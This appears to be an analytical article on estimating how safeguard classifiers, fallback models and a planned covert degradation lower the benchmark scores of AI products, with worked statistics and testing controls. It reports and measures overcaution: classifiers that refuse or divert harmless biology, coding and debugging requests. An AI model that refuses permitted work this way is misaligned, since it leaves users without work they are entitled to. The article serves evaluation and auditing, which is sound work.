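Anthropic could separate these effects by running Opus 4.8 alone on the interrupted tasks. If it also scored 18 points below Mythos 5, the choice of tasks would explain the loss. If it scored higher, the handover would probably account for the rest of the loss.

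The difference between 3.7 and 1.1 could also be noise. If the 445 trials of each product were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) = 0.023

or 2.3 points. The gap is then 1.6 standard errors, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.8 to +8.2 points. Both zero and 1.1 are inside that interval.

The trials are not fully independent, because five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If Anthropic reran the same 89 tasks, the results would probably vary less than this calculation implies, since a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. But as a measure of command-line work in general, the results are less certain than the calculation implies, because the 445 trials cover only 89 tasks.

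Anthropic could make the comparison more precise by running the classifiers on Mythos 5's trials without blocking anything, recording which ones they would have stopped, and comparing only those with Fable 5's interrupted trials. This would remove the chance differences in the other 352 trials. If Mythos 5 solved 88 percent of the flagged trials and Fable 5 solved 70 percent, the standard error of the overall gap would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.2.

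### Biology and chemistry

The safeguards probably reduce Fable 5's performance most in the sciences. At launch, Anthropic applied the model's fallback to most requests about biology and chemistry. It said it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner.

The system card has life-science scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If every task falls back to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 does as well after a fallback as it does by itself, the difference between those two scores is how much the safeguards lower performance.

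| Test | Mythos 5 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) | Estimated safeguard cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABBench2, questions about patents | 79.8 | 68.8 | 11.0 |
| Structural biology | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| Troubleshooting of laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems human experts could not solve | 46.1 | 40.0 | 6.1 |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 |
| SingleCellBench (gene activity in single cells) | 59.3 | 58.2 | 1.1 |

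The assumption that nearly everything falls back is reasonable for June. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

The assumption about Opus 4.8 is safer for short questions than for long tasks, because Opus 4.8 has no earlier work to take over when the classifier stops the first message. If the classifier stops a bioinformatics analysis after an hour, the loss could be larger than the table shows, as it may have been on Terminal-Bench.

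An API customer without fallback would lose far more. In organic chemistry, the loss would be up to 90.1 points instead of 3.9, because the product would answer hardly anything.

The classifiers can also affect tasks that only look like biology. Anthropic measured a drop in Fable 5's score on FigQA, which tests whether a model can read figures from biology papers. It attributed the drop to classifiers flagging the images, since the model's vision had not changed. Reading charts is not an especially dangerous skill, but Anthropic intended some of the other losses, because knowing how to fix a protocol can also help someone grow a pathogen.

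### The gap in version 5.1

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 launch announcement for version 5.1, gives scores for both products on a newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, a gap of 5.1 percentage points.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, gives the standard error as about 2 points per model and concludes that the gap is real. That is a little too confident. The standard error of the difference is

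√(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points

so the gap is 1.8 standard errors, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to +10.6 points.

The June and September results are more convincing together. If their errors are independent, gaps of 1.6 and 1.8 standard errors combine to (1.6 + 1.8)/√2, or 2.4. This is fairly good evidence that the safeguards lower scores on command-line tasks. The combined figure would overstate the effect on other kinds of work, because the four other pairs from June showed almost no gap.

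It is less clear how much the safeguards lower the score. According to paddo, a footnote to the launch table attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Anthropic also says it tested Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards. Both statements can be true if the company updated the safeguards between the test and the release, in which case customers would lose less than 5.1 points.

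The 66 tasks are in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and programming for graphics chips. paddo argues that none of them is about cybersecurity, so the whole loss is on work the cyber safeguards were never meant to affect. That may be right, but a list of the interrupted tasks would be better evidence than the test's general description, because low-level programming can look a lot like the early steps of an exploit.

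Leaving chance aside, the gap also means that the safeguards interrupted at least 5.1 percent of trials. The share would be that low only if Mythos 5.1 would have solved every interrupted trial and the fallback model solved none. If falling back lowered the score on interrupted trials by 18 points on average, as in June, the share would be about 29 percent.

Fallback did not apply to every test in the September table. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of desktop computer use, Anthropic gave both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, only Fable 5 received these zeros. In all other cases, Opus 4.8 finished the cybersecurity tasks and the newer Opus 5 finished the biology tasks.

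These rules affect comparisons between versions. The AutomationBench score rose from 17.1 percent for Fable 5 to 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Some of that increase may come from the zeros, so a reader can't treat all 14.3 points as an improvement in the model.

### How to score a blocked task

Outside testers faced the same choice when they evaluated Fable 5 in June. They could not test Mythos 5, so they had to decide what to do with the tasks the classifiers stopped. Let f be the share of all tasks that the classifiers stopped, a Fable 5's accuracy on the tasks it completed by itself, and o the fallback model's accuracy on the rest.

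| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| With fallback | (1 − f)a + fo |
| Refusals count as failures | (1 − f)a |
| Only tasks Fable 5 completed itself | a |

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers toward Fable 5's score on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. About 8 percent of the tasks, most of them science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5 scored 64.9 and ranked first. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes the entry as Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" and puts it four points ahead of Opus 4.8 itself.

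That four-point lead can be used to estimate how much the safeguards lower Fable 5's index score. On the 8 percent of tasks that fell back, Fable 5's entry should do about as well as Opus 4.8, so the lead must come from the other 92 percent, where it averages 4/0.92, or about 4.3 points. If Fable 5 without safeguards had the same lead on every task, the safeguards lower its index score by about a third of a point. If falling back lowered the score on the affected tasks by 18 points, as on Terminal-Bench, the reduction would be 1.4 points.

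Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. The overall index score barely differed, at 75.14 percent with fallback and 74.92 percent with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

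The two GPQA scores also show roughly how often the classifiers intervened, assuming they stopped the same questions in both cases. The 37.6-point difference comes from correct answers by Opus 4.8, so at least 37.6 percent of the questions fell back to it. Fable 5 answered 55.6 percent correctly by itself, so at most 44.4 percent fell back. Opus 4.8 must then have answered at least about 85 percent of the questions it received correctly.

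Mythos 5 scored 94.1 percent on the same questions in Anthropic's own test. By that comparison, the safeguards lower Fable 5's score by 0.9 points with fallback, which is less than two questions, and by 38.5 points without it. Different testers produced the scores, so the true effect with fallback could easily be zero, but the drop without fallback is far too big to come from a difference in testing methods.

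Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable results, used both the first and third rules. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks the safeguards diverted and 22.0 percent overall.

Those figures are not quite consistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, but the weighted average of 22.8 and 17.6 is 22.0 only if about 15 percent were diverted. The rates probably cover different sets of tasks, so they are a poor basis for calculating how much the safeguards reduce performance.

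Leaving out blocked tasks can also bias the scores, because the classifiers don't block tasks at random. If they block mostly hard science problems, the remaining test is easier and every model's score goes up. Comparisons are fair only if the other models' scores also leave out those tasks. The leaderboard that dropped nine of Fable 5.2's tasks has the same problem.

The best scoring rule for a buyer is the one that matches how they will use the model. A company using Anthropic's apps should look at the score with fallback, while a company whose software calls the API without fallback should count refusals as failures. Neither score is a good estimate of W in a subject the classifiers often block, because the score with fallback includes another model's answers and the score without it includes zeros for questions the model never attempted.

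Testers also had to notice the fallbacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers could have published a score that combined two models' results as if it came from one.

### How often the classifiers intervene in ordinary use

Benchmarks contain more science and low-level programming than most people's work. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. If an interrupted session lost as much as an interrupted Terminal-Bench trial, the average loss across all sessions would be less than 0.9 points.

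The per-session rate depends on how long sessions are. If each request independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a classifier, 0.1 percent of sessions with one request would be interrupted, compared with 4.9 percent of sessions with 50 requests. People who give the model long programming tasks would see interruptions in a much larger share of their sessions than people who ask single questions, even if their requests were no more suspicious.

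The rate also varies with the kind of work, as refusal rates do, so a company can estimate its own rate better from its logs than from Anthropic's average.

Fable 5's interruptions probably became more frequent in July. On June 12 the U.S. government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The paired scores from June predate this change, so they may understate what programmers lost in July.

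Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block even requests that have only a small chance of being harmful, and calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more dangerous requests and makes jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless material. It also blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5's margin was much wider than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches.

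Anthropic narrowed the safeguards in September. It says the biology safeguards now fire 85 percent less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than at Fable 5's launch. Claude Code users can expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) connects the change to complaints from developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

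These cuts should not be applied to the 5 percent figure. The 85 percent cut covers only basic questions, and life sciences research still goes to an Opus model. The 60 percent cut appears to be measured from the stricter July classifier. If that classifier had doubled the rate from 5 to 10 percent of sessions, a 60 percent cut would bring it to 4 percent, only slightly below the June rate.

Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean more accurate classifiers, because Anthropic also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. A classifier that stops fewer security researchers because their work is now allowed is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. More accurate classifiers and looser rules both reduce how much legitimate work the safeguards block, but looser rules also give up some protection. Even after both changes, Fable 5.1's safeguards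 are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, according to Anthropic's September system card.

### What the two products have in common

None of these numbers measure any performance lost to safety training, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have had the same safety training. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version's performance with the final model's, and says only that it expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

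A small performance loss from safeguards doesn't mean that the loss from safety training is small. A developer can prevent misuse mainly through training, mainly through classifiers, or through a mix of both. Two companies' products might refuse the same requests, with most of the loss coming from training at one company and from classifiers at the other. Fable 5's 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench therefore can't serve as an estimate of another company's loss from safeguards, let alone its total loss.

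Fallback can hide some of the performance lost to safety training. paddo quotes the September system card as saying that fallback models answer some requests Mythos 5.1 would have refused. If one of these requests is legitimate, Mythos 5.1 scores zero on it, while Fable 5.1 passes it to an Opus model and gets an answer, so the safeguards raise the score on that request. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 could therefore score the same on a whole test because a few such gains offset an equal number of losses.

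## Testing the same product before and after a change

Few companies sell the same model under two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but any outsider can test a product before and after a safety update. They run a set of tasks before the update, run the same tasks again afterward, and attribute any drop in the score to the update.

Let P again be the helpful-only score, k the safety-training cost and g the safeguard cost, so that the product scores D = P − k − g. With 1 for the first date and 2 for the second, the drop is

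D₁ − D₂ = (P₁ − P₂) + (k₂ − k₁) + (g₂ − g₁)

The drop measures the effect of the update's safety changes only if P stayed the same, which means that the company changed nothing except safety. Even then, it excludes any loss from earlier safety training. If safety training lowered the score by 5 points before the update and by 7 afterwards, the tester sees only the 2-point difference.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

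In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. In the first version of the study, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience. They also set 50 easy programming problems, and the share of answers that ran as written and solved the problem fell from 52 to 10 percent.

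In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the apparent decline. They pointed out that all 500 numbers tested were prime, and when they tried composite (non-prime) numbers, the decline disappeared. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

To see why the choice of numbers matters, let π be the share of primes in the test, t the share of primes that the model calls prime, and u the share of composites that it calls prime. Then

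accuracy = πt + (1 − π)(1 − u)

When every number in the test is prime, π (the share of primes) is 1, and accuracy equals t, the rate at which the model calls primes prime. The test can't detect whether the model also calls composites prime. Two models that ignore the number and guess can therefore get different scores because one guesses "prime" more often.

| Model | Primes only (%) | Composites only (%) | Half of each (%) |
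|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "prime" 97.6% of the time | 97.6 | 2.4 | 50 |
| Guesses "prime" 2.4% of the time | 2.4 | 97.6 | 50 |

Neither model can tell a prime from a composite, but a test made up of primes shows a collapse from one to the other.

The programming result had a similar weakness. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which make the code display neatly on a web page. The marks are not part of the program, so a correct program failed the test unless someone removed them first. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's answers automatically would have had a problem, but could have fixed it with a line or two of code.

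Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. The June score is about what a model would get by calling every number composite on an even mix of primes and composites. The two sides still disagree about the March version, because the revised study found that it identified most numbers of both kinds correctly.

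The revised study also suggests why accuracy fell. The prompt told the model to think step by step. In March the model wrote out its steps, and its answers averaged 638.3 characters. In June they averaged 3.9 characters, just enough for a yes or no. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points compared with asking for a bare answer, but it made no difference in June. The June version may still have been able to do the divisions, but the prompt no longer made it write them out.

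### Changed behavior or lost capability

A model's capability is roughly the highest score it can get with any reasonable prompt, while its behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. A before-and-after test with a single prompt measures only the change in score for that prompt. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that getting the same results from GPT-4 took slightly different prompts, but they found no evidence that it had lost capability.

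Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is out of date. They reasoned that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, so an update a few months later would mainly change behavior. Developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, which they can repeat. And in Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten minutes of training on bare refusals nearly halved a reasoning model's average score, though nobody tested whether a better prompt would have restored it.

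For a buyer, the distinction matters only if they can find the better prompt. A company that has to rewrite and retest hundreds of prompts after an update loses time even if the model is as capable as before. To measure both the disruption to existing prompts and any change in capability, a tester can report the score with the old prompt and the best score from a handful of new ones.

It is also doubtful that safety training caused the drop. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 did become stricter over the same three months, answering 21 percent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June. But nothing in the study links that change to the drop on prime numbers, and OpenAI had not explained what it changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) suggested that the missing release notes might be the more important issue. In the formula above, P, k and g may all have changed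 at once.

### Fable 5 before and after July 1

Testers had a much better opportunity when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, because Anthropic had announced that the change was the stricter cybersecurity classifier described above. Users soon complained that the model itself had become worse.

Fable 5's debugging score on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, reportedly fell from 86.2 to 25.9. According to paddo, a rerun by the benchmark's makers showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

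Fallback alone is an unlikely explanation for a drop of 60 points. If Opus 4.8 had answered every single task, and the handover did no harm, 25.9 would be Opus 4.8's own score, far below what one would expect from a model that usually trails Fable 5 by much less. Counting blocked tasks as failures could explain it more easily. If the blocked tasks were typical and nothing else had changed, the classifier would have had to stop

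1 − 25.9/86.2 = 70 percent

of the tasks that Fable 5 had previously been allowed to finish. A small number of tasks or a change in settings could also have contributed. Without the number of tasks and a record of which ones the classifier stopped, the 60-point drop is not a usable estimate of the safeguard cost.

Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, ran a more informative test. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July versions on two benchmarks. APEX-SWE covers software work in two parts. Integration is mostly about building things, and Observability is about diagnosing faults from the records that running software produces. APEX-Agents covers professional-services tasks, most of which a cybersecurity classifier should not affect.

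| Test | June (%) | July (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.7 | 50.3 | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.3 | 59.3 | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, average of the two | 65.5 | 54.8 | −10.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6 | 43.3 | −0.3 |

Nearly all of the loss is in debugging, where Anthropic had said to expect more false alarms. If the whole model had become worse, the other scores should have fallen too.

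More frequent fallback could also account for the whole drop without any change to the weights, since Fable 5's July score is still above Opus 4.8's. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) put Fable 5 about 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Observability, so Opus 4.8 scored about 44 percent. If Opus 4.8 does as well after a fallback as it does alone, sending it an extra share f of typical tasks would lower Fable 5's score by 26f points. A drop of 19.3 points would take an f of about 74 percent. That is a large share, but a smaller one would be enough if the handovers themselves caused failures, as they may have on Terminal-Bench.

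Chance is unlikely to explain the drop on Observability. The scores are consistent with 100 tasks attempted three times each. Even if the three attempts always agreed, leaving effectively 100 results per date, the standard error of the drop would be about 7 points. The observed drop is nearly three times that. The 2-point drop on Integration could easily be noise.

A tester can use the less affected tasks to correct for anything else that changed between the two dates:

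estimated effect = drop on affected tasks − drop on control tasks

This is called a difference in differences. With Integration as the control, the estimate is 19.3 − 2.0, or 17.3 points. With APEX-Agents, it is 19.0 points. Integration is the better control for a general change in coding ability, but the classifier may also have interrupted some Integration tasks, which would make 17.3 too low.

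The APEX-Agents control is less exact than it looks in the table. Mercor's June announcement gave Fable 5's score as 45.0 percent, plus or minus 4.1, while the July comparison gives the June score as 43.6. Either figure suggests that little changed, but neither rules out a general decline of a few points. The July runs also used about 6 percent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which may be chance or a sign that Anthropic changed something besides the classifier.

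Mercor measured the increase in g, the safeguard cost. Fable 5 already had classifiers in June, so the total safeguard cost on these tasks in July was probably larger than the drop. If the weights stayed the same, the safety-training cost did not contribute to the drop.

### Worse answers without notice

For one kind of request, Anthropic originally planned a safeguard that users would not see. The first version of the June system card, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that Fable 5 would become less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. It would not refuse or pass the request to another model. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

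- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors, described earlier, alter the model's internal state.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a developer can switch on and off.

The last of these makes it harder to distinguish safety training from safeguards, because a company can train a weaker version of the model and use it only for selected requests.

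Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It justified the measure by saying that Fable 5 might speed up AI development at companies without comparable safety measures. Many researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 work, calling the plan "appalling". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried the plan would stop academic researchers from testing the model properly.

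The day after the release, Anthropic apologized and replaced the measure with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false alarms because of its work on the classifiers. More requests could therefore have been affected, but testers could now count them.

A refusal count would have missed the original measure. In the earlier notation, r is the share of requests refused, a is the accuracy on the rest, and c is the accuracy the unrestricted model would have had on those same answered requests. Hidden degradation leaves r at zero and lowers a, so the whole loss is in c − a. To an outsider, the weakened answers look like those of a model that is not very good at building training systems. The outsider may even count them as evidence that the product is not overcautious.

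### Detecting hidden degradation

Testing a random selection of requests would be impractical. If 0.03 percent of requests are affected, a tester would need about 10,000 ordinary requests to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have to recognize it. The tester instead has to guess which subject the company is restricting and ask about it.

Suppose they guess correctly and the measure lowers the success rate from 80 to 70 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent attempts needed in each group is

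n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

That means 290 attempts with the degradation and 290 without. The second group is difficult to obtain because Fable 5 launched with this safeguard, leaving no earlier version to test, and outsiders could not use Mythos 5.

One option is to write each task in two versions, one for building a data pipeline to train a large language model and one for building the same pipeline to train a weather model. Fable 5 does both versions, and Opus 4.8 does both as a control. If Fable 5 does worse on the language-model tasks and Opus 4.8 does not, hidden degradation is a plausible explanation. The control roughly doubles the number of attempts needed in each group, and the test fails if the classifier flags both versions or neither.

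Researchers have also developed statistical tests for changes in a model behind an API. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of the API's current answers with a sample from an earlier date and tests whether both could have come from the same model. *You've Changed* (2025) makes a similar comparison using statistics computed from the text, and can also detect a change in the proportions when requests are split between two models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model can change which word it produces, so these prompts are good at revealing small changes. The method needs only the output and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable alternatives.

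These tests work best when a change affects every answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines how detection depends on the share of answers that come from a substituted model. When the share is very small, the sample contains too few altered answers for the test to detect the change. Monitoring prompts about primes or poetry would also never trigger a classifier that looks for work on language models. The tester would have to use requests about the restricted subject and collect answers to them before the change. A statistical difference shows only that the answers changed, so someone still has to grade them to find out whether they became worse.

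A company could make detection harder still by applying a measure only to certain customers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that hidden interventions could target a particular group or even one person, so a tester's own account might get normal answers. It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that an employee who discovered one would have clear grounds to report it. The simplest way to measure the effect of safeguards is to let an auditor switch them off and on, which Brundage and colleagues include in their lowest level of access.

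### Controls for a repeated test

The GPT-4 and Fable 5 cases suggest five controls:

1. Keep the model version fixed. If the company offers dated versions, the tester should request the same one each time and write down the date of every run, because safeguards can change while the version name stays the same. In June, Fable 5 treated the question "What is protein?" as grounds for a downgrade, and a few days later it answered normally, according to Understanding AI. Comparing two versions creates a different problem. Fable 5 failed three times at a programming task worded like a security report, and Fable 5.1 solved it, as Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, found. Anthropic had changed both the model and its safeguards, so the result can't show which made the difference.

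2. Use the same settings and scoring. This includes the prompt, the reasoning effort, the tools, and whether fallback is on. The scoring program should ignore harmless formatting, and a few alternative prompts will show whether a drop is specific to one wording.

3. Repeat the runs on both dates. On a bug-fixing benchmark with a maximum of 105 points, Product Compass found that running a configuration three times moved its score from the first run by a median of 1.8 points. In 2 of 36 cases it moved by more than 5. A single run before and a single run after can therefore produce a small "decline" when nothing has changed.

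4. Include tasks that the change should not affect, and choose them in advance. Otherwise a tester may be tempted to pick whichever control gives the more interesting answer.

5. Log which model answered each request. In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on coding agents, Opus 4.8 served 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, according to paddo. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Without the log, a tester would have been describing mostly the wrong model.

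The tester can also use the log to check directly whether the model has become weaker, by comparing scores on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without fallback on both dates. If those scores are the same within the margin of error but the overall score has fallen, the safeguards are the likely cause. Hidden degradation would defeat this check too, because the log would show Fable 5 answering every request.

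The old product usually disappears when the new one arrives, so testers need to save the prompts, full answers, settings and logs before they know a change is coming. A tester who saved only the average score from the first test can't later separate out the blocked tasks or correct a scoring error.
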